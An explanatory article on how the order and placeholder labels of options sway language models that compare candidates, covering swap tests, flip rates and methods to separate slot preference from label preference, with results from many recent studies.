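# Randomising option order and placeholder labels when a language model compares several candidates

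## What happens when a language model compares candidates in a list?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a text. People now use LLMs to make choices, such as which of two chatbot answers is better, which applicant to interview, or which option on an exam paper is correct. The user lists the alternatives in a single prompt and asks the model to pick one. The reply depends partly on what the alternatives contain, but also on each one's position in the prompt and the letter or number that labels it, which are unrelated to merit. Evaluators who want a fair comparison therefore change the order and the labels from one prompt to the next. Some also run the prompt with empty or identical entries to see what the model picks when the alternatives don't differ in content.

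### The parts of a comparison prompt

Here is a short prompt that compares three job applicants.

```
Below are three applications for a post as school librarian.
Choose the strongest. Reply with one letter.

Candidate A has worked in a public library for eight years and has not worked with children.
Candidate B has worked in a school library for two years and runs a reading club.
Candidate C is newly qualified and got top marks in cataloguing.

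Strongest application:
```

The first two lines are the instruction. Below them are three slots, the places in the prompt where a candidate can appear. "Candidate A", "Candidate B" and "Candidate C" are placeholder labels, neutral identifiers for whoever appears beside them. The candidate is the applicant, identified by content, so the librarian with eight years' experience remains the same candidate when the evaluator puts that description last and labels it C. The template is everything that stays the same from prompt to prompt, with fields for the candidates and their labels. In this prompt each label is tied to a slot, so whoever is listed first is also A, but an evaluator can separate the two by labelling the slots C, A, B from top to bottom.

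Real templates are only a little longer. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, published one for an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of several outputs is better. It has fields for a user's question and the answers of "Assistant A" and "Assistant B", and it requires a verdict of A, B, or C for a tie. It also includes the instruction to "avoid any position biases", but their swap test showed that this did not work.

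### Reading the answer

A model writes in tokens, units about the size of a short word, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The librarian prompt ends where a letter should come next, so an evaluator can look up the probabilities of "A", "B" and "C" at that point. Say they are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.08, with the other 0.20 spread over tokens such as "The". The evaluator rescales the three to sum to one, which gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, and records A. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) calls this method first-token probability and writes the rule as arg max P(aᵢ), where aᵢ is the token for the i-th option. The evaluator can also see how close B came, which a letter alone would not show.

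Reading the model's choice from its first token fails when the model does not open with its answer. "I believe the answer is A" starts with a token outside the permitted set. "A possible answer could be C" is worse, because the article "A" is mistaken for a choice of option A. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that the first-token choice and the written answer of Llama2-7b-Chat, an older model, differed in 51.4% of cases on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The model's accuracy was 41.0% when scored by its text and 34.9% when scored by its first token. Cappelletti and colleagues address the problem by prefilling, in which the evaluator writes the start of the reply, such as "The correct option is:", and the model continues from there. Over 14 benchmarks, this raised average accuracy by 25.9 percentage points for Gemma-2-9B and by 1.8 for Ministral-8B, so the size of the problem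 varies a great deal between models.

The alternative is to let the model write and then extract the choice from the text. The choice then depends on the temperature, which AWS's *Request and Response* defines as "the amount of randomness injected into the response". A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. With the numbers above, and counting only replies that are letters, the model returns A half the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the shares become about 60%, 38% and 2%. As T approaches zero, the model returns A on every call (greedy decoding), so the replies look the same whether it favours A slightly or completely.

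Temperature 0 does not guarantee identical replies. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) used it throughout *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, and report that the two of their four judges that reason before answering still gave different verdicts on identical calls.

The strongest commercial models often give an evaluator only text, without token probabilities. These models reason before they answer, so the first token they generate is not the choice. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests that turn reasoning off, and a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error returned when a developer requests token probabilities from a reasoning model. Claude Fable 5.1 always has thinking on and returns an error if a developer prefills the reply, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude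 Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. It also rejects any temperature other than the default, according to LiteLLM, a software layer for calling many companies' models. To estimate probabilities, an evaluator has to repeat the call and count how often each letter is chosen. This is slow, and fifty calls estimate a share near 50% only to within about 14 points either way.

Models with downloadable weights allow more kinds of measurement. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) let Qwen3-8B finish its reasoning, appended the marker that introduces the answer, and then read the probability the model gave each option letter as the next token.

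How much order seems to matter also depends on how the answer is extracted from the model. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight extraction methods on ten open-weight models that predicted people's answers to political surveys. It presented each question's options in the original and the reversed order, with and without letters, and measured how well a model's answers agreed across the versions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. For the largest models, agreement was 0.27 using first-token probabilities and 0.74 when the model was forced to write one of the valid options in a fixed format. The versions differ in labels as well as order, so these figures do not isolate the effect of order. Still, a large order effect measured on first tokens may be much smaller in the same model's written answers.

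### Pairs, lists, rankings and scores

The librarian prompt asks for a choice from a list. Many evaluators prefer pairwise comparison, which shows the model two candidates at a time and asks for the better one. The number of prompts grows quickly, because n candidates form n(n−1)/2 pairs. Twenty applicants make 190 pairs, or 380 prompts if every pair appears in both orders. To turn the wins into a ranking, evaluators use rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) notes that Elo updates its ratings one comparison at a time, so the same results produce different ratings when processed in a different order.

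A model can also sort the whole list in a single reply. Megagon Labs' *Order Matters* found that models showed a similar sensitivity to order in sorting and document-ranking tasks as in multiple-choice questions.

Scoring candidates one at a time removes the effect of candidate order, because each candidate appears alone. Reward models, which supply the training signal for other models, work this way. *JudgeBench* (2024) describes them as scoring each response independently, with the higher score deciding the winner. Zheng and colleagues point out that separate scores may miss small differences that a direct comparison would catch. The prompt also still contains an ordered list of scoring criteria. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), balancing the order inside the rubric instead of fixing it changed which response GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge tested, ranked first in 21–38%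 of cases.

All these formats are widely used. LLM judges rank chatbots on leaderboards and select responses for training. Multiple-choice exams such as MMLU measure what a model knows. Companies have models compare job applicants, and Columbia Business School reports that ChatGPT overwhelmingly favoured the first option in the prompt when evaluating options such as candidates for an opening. Social scientists have models fill in questionnaires on attitudes and values. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) had Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small predict a respondent's masked answers from their other answers. An exam's answer key at least lets researchers see that accuracy changes when the options are reordered, but a hiring prompt has no key, so the choice alone doesn't show whether the model picked an applicant because of the application or its position in the list.

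### One pair in both orders

A slot preference is a tendency to choose a particular slot in the list regardless of which candidate is in it. A label preference is a tendency to choose a particular placeholder label regardless of which candidate has it. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* attributes most of the bias in 20 older models to extra probability on label tokens such as "A". "Preference" here refers only to how often the model chooses a slot or label. A flip occurs when changing only the order of the candidates changes which one the model chooses.

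The simplest test is to run the prompt twice with the same two candidates, X and Y. X is listed first and labelled A in one run, and Y takes that position and label in the other.

| Verdict with X first | Verdict with Y first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | X both times |
| B | A | Y both times |
| A | A | First slot both times: a flip |
| B | B | Second slot both times: a flip |
| Equal | A or B | Tie in one order only |
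| A or B | Equal | Tie in one order only |
| Equal | Equal | Tie in both orders |

When two candidates swap letters between comparisons, a judge that chooses the same candidate both times returns different letters, so a repeated letter means it chose a different candidate.

Zarei and colleagues compute two rates from these outcomes. Let N be the number of pairs, B the number in which the judge chose the same slot in both orders, and U the number with a tie in only one order. The flip rate, which they call strict reversal, is B/N, and total order disagreement is (B + U)/N. If 200 pairs yield 50 same-slot results and 20 ties in only one order, the flip rate is 25% and total disagreement is 35%. When the prompt forbids ties, U is zero and the judge has to choose a slot even for near-ties, so the flip rate is hard to compare with one from a prompt that allowed "Equal".

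Current judges are still far from stable on this test. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot replies containing advertising, an average of 31.40% of verdicts across its eight judges failed to carry over correctly when the order was swapped. Neither rate shows which slot a judge favours, so evaluators also look at positional skew, which is how unevenly the flips fall across the slots. In an extreme case, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 794 pairs in which Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second slot in both orders and only one in which it chose the first slot in both.

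A single verdict that changes when the candidates are swapped is weak evidence of order bias, because a model whose answers vary between identical calls will sometimes change its verdict by chance. Repeating the unswapped prompt shows how often that happens. A verdict that stays the same in both orders can still be wrong, because a judge that favours length will pick the longer candidate each time. Before Zarei and colleagues equalised the length of their news summaries, the longer one won about 74% of decided comparisons.

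### Why a fixed order is unfair

Zheng and colleagues report a case in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. When one answer was listed first, GPT-4 described it as more detailed and covering "a wider range of topics". When the order was reversed, it gave the other answer nearly the same praise. Someone who ran only one order would have received a clear verdict with reasons, and no sign that the verdict depended on the order.

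When the order is fixed, position bias favours the same candidate every time. Suppose a judge picks the first slot regardless of content in 30% of comparisons and decides the rest on content, where X wins 40% of the time. If X is always first, it wins 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 58% of comparisons, despite being the weaker candidate. A larger sample only makes the evaluator more confident in the wrong result. If X is second in half the prompts, its share drops to 43%, so Y wins, though by less than it would on content alone. This is the basic reason for showing every candidate equally often in every slot.

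Real judges do not divide so cleanly into two modes, but Zarei and colleagues interpret their flips in much the same way. They think judges fall back on position when forced to choose between candidates of similar quality.

### Early findings on older models

Two studies from 2023 measured how order affects a model's answers, using models that developers have since replaced several times. Zheng and colleagues called GPT-3.5 twice on each question to generate pairs of very similar answers, a deliberately hard test, and had models judge each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65.0% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2% and Claude-v1 in 23.8%; Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75.0%. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2024) tested exam questions in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, first released in August 2023. Asked where one would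 not want a fox, GPT-4 answered "hen house" when that was option A. When "hen house" was moved to E, GPT-4 answered "outside bedroom window", which was option D both times. The researchers used the correct answers to search for the orders that helped and hurt each model most. The gap in accuracy between those orders ranged from about 13 percentage points, for GPT-4 on logical deduction, to 85, for Llama-2-13b on abstract algebra. Finding these extremes requires an answer key, and an ordinary shuffle would change the score far less. The researchers conjectured that order decides the answer when a model is uncertain between its top two or three options. When they asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models said yes for over 94% of the order-sensitive questions. A model's report of its own uncertainty is weak evidence, but the accuracy gap also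 rose with the error rate across benchmarks, as the conjecture would predict.

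## How strong is slot preference in current models, and which slot does it favour?

Models released since 2023 still favour some slots over others, but the strength of the preference varies widely and the favoured slot is not always the same. Zarei and colleagues measured flip rates of 24% to 53% on news summaries, and in David Rozado's CV comparisons, models chose the first-listed applicant 63.5% of the time. Results for other judges and tasks differ greatly from these figures, and some models favour the last or middle slot.

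### Three judges on the same summaries

*BayesJudge* has the most direct comparison between judges. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared pairs of summaries in both orders at temperature 0, and replied with a single letter (A, B, or C for a tie). A statistical model then separates two influences on each verdict. The first, θ, is how much better summary X is than summary Y. The second, β, is the judge's bonus for whichever summary comes first, which is negative if the judge favours the second slot.

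When X comes first, the log-odds of choosing X over Y (the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities) are 2θ + 2β. When Y comes first, they are 2θ − 2β, because the bonus now helps Y. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 4β, so two orders are enough to separate the judge's slot preference from the quality of the summaries. A single order gives only the sum θ + β.

When two summaries are equally good, θ is zero, so the odds of a judge choosing the second slot over the first are e^(−2β). The table lists these odds and the number of pairs in which each judge chose the same slot in both orders.

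| Judge | β | Odds for the second slot, equal summaries | First slot both times | Second slot both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 1.2 to 1 | 38 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 3.1 to 1 | 27 | 273 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 110 to 1 | 1 | 794 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash is nearly unaffected by order, and the plausible range for its β includes zero, although its remaining flips favour the second slot more often than the first. For Claude Haiku 4.5, order decides nearly every close case. All three models are lightweight and could output only the letter, so these results are a poor guide to larger models that reason before answering.

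### Frontier models on a hard comparison

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari et al., 2026) tested models that do reason before answering. Claude Opus 4.6 planted one methodological flaw in a copy of each of 1,858 experiment designs from published machine-learning papers. The median design was about 1,050 words long, and the median edit changed 2% of the text. The model under test read both versions and picked the one it judged sounder, once with the original first and once with the tampered copy first.

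The prompt doesn't allow ties, so a model that is right in only one order has flipped, meaning it chose a different candidate when the order changed. Opus 4.6 flipped on 871 pairs (47%), Claude Haiku 4.5 on 563 (30%), Opus 4.7 on 435 (23%), GPT-5.5 on 261 (14%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 258 (14%). Opus 5, one of the two strongest models in the test, flipped on an estimated 16–20% of pairs, which is twice the gap between its accuracy over all single prompts (86–88%) and the share of pairs it got right in both orders (77.9%).

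These rates are probably higher than an ordinary mix of comparisons would give, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a panel of models had found easy. They also mostly ran each order once, so some of the flips are random variation between runs. But random variation would favour both slots about equally, and these flips mostly favoured the first slot, since a model that was right in only one order was usually right when the original came first.

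A model that favours the first slot could get those answers right without noticing the flaw. To check for this, the researchers gave Opus 4.7 the reasoning behind each such answer and asked whether it identified the planted flaw. It did in 92% of cases for Opus 4.6 and 76% for Haiku 4.5. These models could find the flaw, but they excused it or gave it too little weight when the flawed design came first. In one example, a model wrote that leaving certain failures out of a win rate "raises a red flag", then praised the same exclusion when the order was reversed. The researchers have no firm explanation, but they suspect that reading the flawed design first distorts how the model judges the original.

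Order had an effect even on pairs that a model judged correctly in both orders. When the original came second, the Opus models often reported lower confidence and wrote longer reasoning. GPT-5.5 showed a weaker effect, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed almost none, though Gemini reported high confidence on every pair. Longer reasoning might itself lower confidence, but that can't be the whole explanation, because several models also wrote longer reasoning on pairs where their confidence stayed the same. An evaluator who records only the verdicts would count all these pairs as unaffected by order.

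### Slot shares over many runs

Slot preference looks much milder in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. Varying the country in charge and the framing produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times at temperature 1, for about 380,000 answers. They shuffled the options before every run and recorded which slot the model chose. With enough shuffling, each option appears in each slot about equally often, so a model that ignored order would choose every slot about equally often.

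The crisis scenarios offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. Without any slot preference, each slot would have received about 20% of the answers, but the actual shares ranged from 16.5% to 22.7%. With nearly 30,000 answers per model, even these small differences are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first slot most often, Llama 4 Maverick the third and Qwen3-235B the fifth.

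The preference was stronger in the arms-control scenarios, which offered only two options, cooperate or decline. The table also shows how often a model gave the same answer in all five runs of a prompt.

| Model | Second slot, arms control | All five runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.9% | 86% |
| GLM-4.7 | 51.0% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.5% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54.7% | 75% |
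| ERNIE 4.5 | 59.4% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8% | 63% |
| Qwen3-235B | 63.3% | 63% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.3% | 49% |

The models with the largest slot preference tend to be among the less consistent, which makes sense when every run uses a fresh order. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an exception, since its answers varied a lot between runs but hardly favoured either slot.

Slot shares also set a minimum for the flip rate. Suppose a model sees each pair of options in both orders. It chooses each slot once if it picks the same option both times, and chooses one slot twice if it flips. The gap between the two slot shares therefore equals the percentage of pairs where it chooses the second slot twice minus the percentage where it chooses the first slot twice. For Llama 4 Maverick the gap is 65.3 − 34.7, or about 31 points, so at least 31% of its pairs would flip. The shares don't set a maximum, because a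 model that favours the first slot in half the scenarios and the second slot in the other half would have even shares and could still flip on every pair.

Jensen and colleagues conclude that these distributions are "not a major cause for concern". That is reasonable for their results, which average over shuffled prompts, but less reasonable for someone who asks Llama 4 Maverick once and acts on the answer. The first option in their prompts was always labelled A, so some of the preference could be for the letter rather than the position.

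In the scenario about whether a country should pursue nuclear weapons, the slot shares were almost exactly even for every model, because the models recommended against it at least 99% of the time, wherever that option appeared. When a model prefers one candidate strongly enough, order doesn't affect its choice, so a test on easy comparisons can hide a slot preference.

Accuracy is an even less sensitive measure of slot preference. *PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) gave models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, each with one reply that had succeeded and one that had failed. To limit slot preference, it had the model rate both replies from 1 to 4, with no ties, and counted the higher-rated reply as the model's choice. The successful reply was A in 100 threads and B in the other 100, so a model that always favoured one slot would score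 50%. The best model scored 76%, but a model that chose by slot in 48% of the threads and got all the others right would score the same. Rating the replies separately may well help, but order could still have an effect because both ratings come from one prompt in which one reply precedes the other.

### Good options, poor options and the middle slot

Which slot a model favours can also depend on how good the candidates are. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B, three small models that are now old. The models chose between job applicants and, in a separate task, between paint colours for a child's room. The paint task avoids the associations that come with names and genders.

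Each task had four quality tiers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the résumés, from outstanding to barely qualified, for four professions: mechanical engineer, registered nurse, journalist and real estate agent. Each model suggested its own colours, so the sets differ between models. For GPT-4o-mini, the top tier included Aqua Mist and Soft Sky Blue, and the bottom tier included Onyx and Obsidian. The researchers checked that models chose colours from a higher tier more often than those from the tier below.

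The models saw every pair of options in both orders and every set of three in all six. In the colour test, they chose which of two named colours was best for a child's room. The colours had no letter or number labels, so any effect of order came from the slot. The researchers ran each order of each colour pair 50 times at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1. For the résumés, they attached common American names, swapped the names between résumés, and made 768 same-gender comparisons per model at each temperature.

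The table shows how often each model chose the first slot at temperature 1. Without a slot preference, every entry would be near 50%, because each candidate was first half the time. The last row is from a later repeat of the colour test with Claude 4 Sonnet.

| Model and task | Top tier | Second tier | Third tier | Bottom tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, colours | 98% | 89% | 31% | 21% |
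| Claude 3 Haiku, colours | 73% | 15% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, colours | 72% | 86% | 60% | 16% |
| GPT-4o-mini, résumés | 100% | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, résumés | 63% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B, résumés | 82% | 83% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, colours | 91% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

In every row, the model prefers the first slot in the top tier and the second slot in the bottom tier. Claude 3 Haiku switches after the top tier, while Llama 3 8B on colours switches only in the bottom tier.

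Yin and colleagues deliberately picked pairs in which neither candidate won consistently, so order had the best chance of deciding the outcome. A typical shortlist would contain clearer differences, so swapping the order would change the model's choice less often. Picking close pairs doesn't explain why the favoured slot changes with the candidates' quality, though.

With three candidates, the models again favoured the first slot when the options were good. GPT-4o-mini chose it 81% of the time with top-tier colours and 90% of the time with top-tier résumés. With poorer options, the preference moved to a later slot, but not always to the last. GPT-4o-mini chose the middle slot 83% of the time with third-tier colours and 82–92% of the time with résumés in the three lower tiers. Claude 3 Haiku chose the middle slot 69% of the time with bottom-tier colours, but the last slot 74% of the time with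 bottom-tier résumés. At temperature 0, Llama 3 8B split its choices among second-tier colours evenly between the first and last slots and never chose the middle. In a small test with four colours, all three models also chose some slots more often than others.

Order usually influenced the choice more than gender did, though the two could favour different applicants. For GPT-4o-mini, the favoured slot won 93.6% of comparisons between applicants of the same gender and 92.8% of those between a man and a woman. In the second tier, where it favoured the second slot, it chose the first slot 41% of the time when a woman was there and 6% when a man was. Claude 3 Haiku also preferred some names for no obvious reason, choosing Christopher Taylor over Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons.

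The researchers suggest that a model compares each option with an implicit standard from its training data, then favours the first option if it is above that standard and penalises it if it is below. They acknowledge that this doesn't explain the middle slot. They also propose using slot preference as a rough signal of quality, since a strong preference for the first slot would suggest that both candidates are good. Because the switch point varies, this signal is hard to use without first calibrating it for the model and the task.

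Recent evidence for the quality pattern is limited. Claude 4 Sonnet showed it clearly, but the test used only one pair of colours per quality tier, and Anthropic has since released several newer models. The preference for the first slot in *Tampered ML* also fits the pattern, since the designs came from highly rated papers, but that study had no tier of poor designs for comparison.

### Does order only break ties?

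The effect of order is fairly harmless if it only breaks ties when a model has no preference, but it is a bigger problem if it can make the model choose a candidate it would otherwise rank lower. At temperature 0 the two cases look the same, because in both the model picks the same slot each time and each candidate wins half the prompts. In the colour test, all twelve combinations of model and tier showed this pattern, with the same slot winning at least 98% of the time.

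Yin and colleagues separate the two cases by repeating the comparison at temperature 1, where a weak preference can show up. They count how often candidate a beats candidate b, using equal numbers of prompts in each order, and sort the pairs into three classes.

| Class | a's share at temperature 0 | a's share at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust preference for a | about 100% | above 50% |
| Fragile preference for a | about 50% | above 50% |
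| Indifferent | about 50% | 50% |

Their worked example shows how a fragile preference arises. Suppose the model values option a at 5 and option b at 5.1, and adds 0.2 to whichever is in the first slot. When option a comes first, the model compares 5.2 with 5.1 and chooses a. When option b comes first, it compares 5.3 with 5 and chooses b. At temperature 0 it therefore always chooses the first slot, even though it values b more.

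Now suppose temperature 1 adds a random amount to the first option's score, with every value between −0.4 and 0.4 equally likely. With a first, a wins if 5.2 plus the noise is at least 5.1. The noise must then be at least −0.1, which has probability 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so b wins with probability 0.375. With b first, b wins if the noise is at least −0.3, which has probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. Over the two orders, b wins (0.375 + 0.875)/2 = 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference.

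How well the method works depends on the amount of noise. If the noise runs from −w to w, and w is at least 0.3, b's share over the two orders is 0.5 + 0.05/w. The method works because the slot bonus cancels out. But with w at 4, b's share is only 51.25%, and it would take about 6,000 answers to tell that from an even split. With w below 0.1, the noise is too small to overcome the bonus, so the model still chooses the first slot every time and looks indifferent.

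With 600 answers per pair, eight of the twelve colour pairs showed a statistically significant preference that had not shown up at temperature 0. Most of these preferences were small, but Llama 3 8B chose Hot Pink over Burgundy 65% of the time. At temperature 0 it had picked whichever colour came second, so it picked Burgundy when Burgundy was second, despite its overall preference for Hot Pink. For résumés, five of twelve pairs showed a preference, the largest being 66% to 34%.

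The résumé count may be too low. Claude 3 Haiku showed no preference in any tier, but in the bottom two tiers it chose the second slot at least 99% of the time, even at temperature 1. The noise there is too weak to reveal a preference, so those pairs could be fragile instead of indifferent. Conversely, an apparent preference may not reflect a judgement of quality. A model might write "Hot Pink" more often because the phrase is more common, not because it judges the colour to be better. The classes describe how a model tends to answer, and "inferior" means only the option it chooses less often.

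*Tampered ML* avoids this problem because one design in each pair is better regardless of the model's own preferences. Human reviewers confirmed the planted flaw in an estimated 86% of pairs. Frontier models often identified the flaw but still chose the flawed design when it came first, which is hard to explain as tie-breaking.

Even so, order matters most when candidates are close. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios described by expected return and risk. For models with downloadable weights, they could read the score the model gave each letter before converting the scores to probabilities. They wrote the gap between the scores of A and B as

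Δu = α + θ₁Δμ + θ₂ΔR + η

where Δμ is the difference in expected return, ΔR the difference in a measure based on risk and return, and η whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The position term, α, is a fixed bonus for the first option, which was always labelled A. A fixed bonus changes the choice only when the difference in value between the portfolios is smaller than the bonus. Yin and colleagues' example works the same way, with a difference of 0.1 and a bonus of 0.2.

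Buchanan and Foster report that slot preference appeared when models chose between nearly identical portfolios. When the two portfolios were identical, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose one slot almost every time, while Llama 3.1 8B split its choices much more evenly. All seven downloadable models except Gemma 4 leaned towards the first option.

All twelve models also passed the test of preferring a portfolio with higher return and lower risk. But the researchers first combined the two orders to remove the slot bonus, so a model with a perfect score could still choose wrongly in a single order. They also point out that choosing by slot does no harm when the portfolios are identical. Choosing that way between two nearly equal job applicants does cause harm, because only one of them gets the job.

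A single value of α for each model also can't describe how slot preference switches between good and poor options. GPT-4o-mini chose the first slot for every top-tier résumé at temperature 1, the second slot for every bottom-tier one, and mostly the second slot when judging summaries. An evaluator therefore can't assume one direction or size of preference, even for one model, and has to measure it on the task at hand, using candidates that match the real ones in how good they are and how close they are in quality.

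## Does the model favour the place or the label?

Measuring a model's preference on the task at hand does not by itself show whether the model favours a label or a position. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the options from a Ukrainian exam for judges without the questions, and it answered A on 92% of items. The model may favour the letter A or whichever option comes first, and the result fits both explanations because the first option was always labelled A.

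Rotating the candidates doesn't show whether the model favours the place or the letter if the letters still run A, B, C down the page, because a candidate who moves to the top also becomes A. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own rotated orders.

### Moving labels and slots independently

To separate a preference for a slot from a preference for a label, the evaluator varies the order of the labels as well as the order of the candidates. With two slots, the labels can run A, B or B, A from the top. If each candidate appears equally often in every combination of slot and label, differences in the candidates' quality cancel out. The share of choices that go to the first slot, averaged over the two label orders, then measures the slot preference. The share that go to label A, averaged the same way, measures the label preference.

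| First slot chosen, labels A, B | First slot chosen, labels B, A | First slot overall | Label A overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| 70% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| 70% | 60% | 65% | 55% |
| 50% | 80% | 65% | 35% |

In the usual layout, where A comes first, the first three models look identical, although one responds only to the slot, one only to the label and one to both. The fourth looks fair in that layout because its preference for the first slot cancels its bias against the letter A.

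Some real models come close to the pure cases. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, asked models to pick any one of four identifiers, ZK, MP, RV and QT, and told them that the identifiers had no meaning. The order changed between requests. A version of Cohere's Command model chose RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, and it chose the four slots 10, 15, 13 and 10 times. Grok 3 chose the first slot in all 50 of its answers, so the number of times it chose each identifier (9, 16, 11 and 14) depended only on how often that identifier came first. The identifiers didn't stand for any candidates, so nothing competed with these preferences, which would probably be weaker in a real comparison.

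### Job applicants called A and B

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) reports the most complete test on a hiring task. Thirteen models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 professions, with no names or signs of gender in the CVs. Rozado then gave 22 models a job description and two CVs from the same profession, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and asked which applicant was better qualified. Each pair appeared twice, the second time with the names swapped between the CVs. Of the 30,800 requests (22 × 70 × 10 × 2), 30,690 produced a valid choice. The models explained their choices at length, and GPT-4o-mini extracted the chosen name from each explanation.

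The 22 models chose the woman 56.9% of the time, and each favoured women by a statistically significant margin. They also chose the first-listed applicant 63.5% of the time. That preference was significant for 21 models, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking favoured the second applicant. These prompts identified the applicants by randomly chosen names, so the 63.5% reflects a preference for the first position rather than for the letter A.

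Rozado next replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman. The two again swapped positions, so each label came first half the time and the preference for one slot cancelled out. The models chose A in 52.3% of cases. Twelve of the 22 models favoured A significantly and two favoured B.

A was always the man and won 52.3% of the time. The models had no information about gender, so the whole gap came from the label, but someone who tabulated these results by gender might report a slight bias in favour of men.

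On these numbers, the slot shifted choices 13.5 points away from an even split and the label only 2.3. The comparison is rough, because the slot figure comes from the experiment with names and the label figure from the one with letters. The label average also combines models that favour opposite labels, so it understates how much the label affects some of them.

### What alternating the labels achieves

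In a further experiment, Rozado alternated the labels, so that the man was Candidate A in half the comparisons and Candidate B in the other half. Men and women now won equally often in every model. It would be easy to read this as a cure for the label preference, but the result follows from arithmetic. If a model chooses A with probability a, and gender is hidden, the men's share is

½a + ½(1 − a) = ½

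whatever a is. With a at 52.3% the men win half the time, and they would also win half the time if the model answered A to every prompt. Rozado calls the experiment a "sanity check", which is about right. A clear departure from parity would have pointed to a mistake in assigning the labels or recording the answers. Parity itself gives no information about whether the models had stopped favouring A, and there is no reason to think they had.

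Alternating the labels is still worthwhile because it keeps the model's preference for A from distorting the comparison between men and women when gender is visible. Suppose a model chooses A 52.3% of the time, and a visible gender cue lowers a man's chance by 6.9 points, which is how far the result was from an even split in the experiment with names. If the two effects simply add, a man wins 45.4% of the time as Candidate A and 40.8% as Candidate B. A study that always called the man A would report 45.4% and understate the preference for women by a third. Alternating the labels gives the average, 43.1%, which reflects only the effect of gender.

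Randomisation helps the comparison between groups, but in any single decision the applicant who happens to be Candidate A still has a small advantage. That advantage goes to different applicants across runs, which doesn't help a hiring manager who runs the prompt only once.

### Evidence that the label matters more

*Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* bases its conclusion about label tokens on two experiments. In one, the researchers shuffled the letters, so a list might run B, D, A, C from the top. In the other, they removed the letters and had the model give the text of its chosen option. To measure bias, they calculated the share of questions the model got right when the correct answer was A, and did the same for the other letters. The standard deviation of those shares is near zero for a model that treats the letters alike. These are the results for GPT-3.5-turbo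 on MMLU.

| Labels | Spread between letters or slots | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2% |
| A, B, C, D shuffled | 5.1 | 63.9% |
| a, b, c, d | 6.8 | 67.0% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3.8 | 65.8% |
| (A), (B), (C), (D) | 8.1 | 66.5% |
| None | 1.0 | 66.7% |

Nearly all of the bias remained after shuffling, which spreads any preference for a position evenly over the letters, so the remaining bias is a preference for particular letters. Deleting the letters, which leaves only the position preference, removed almost all of the bias. Deletion reduced the spread on MMLU by an average of 6.4 points across all 20 models.

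Some models did not follow the average. Removing the letters raised the spread from 7.5 to 9.6 for Llama-2-13B and from 4.1 to 4.9 for Llama-2-70B. The researchers suggest that slot and label preferences had been counteracting each other in these models, as in the last row of the invented example above. In other models, including LLaMA-30B and Falcon-40B, much of the bias remained without the letters.

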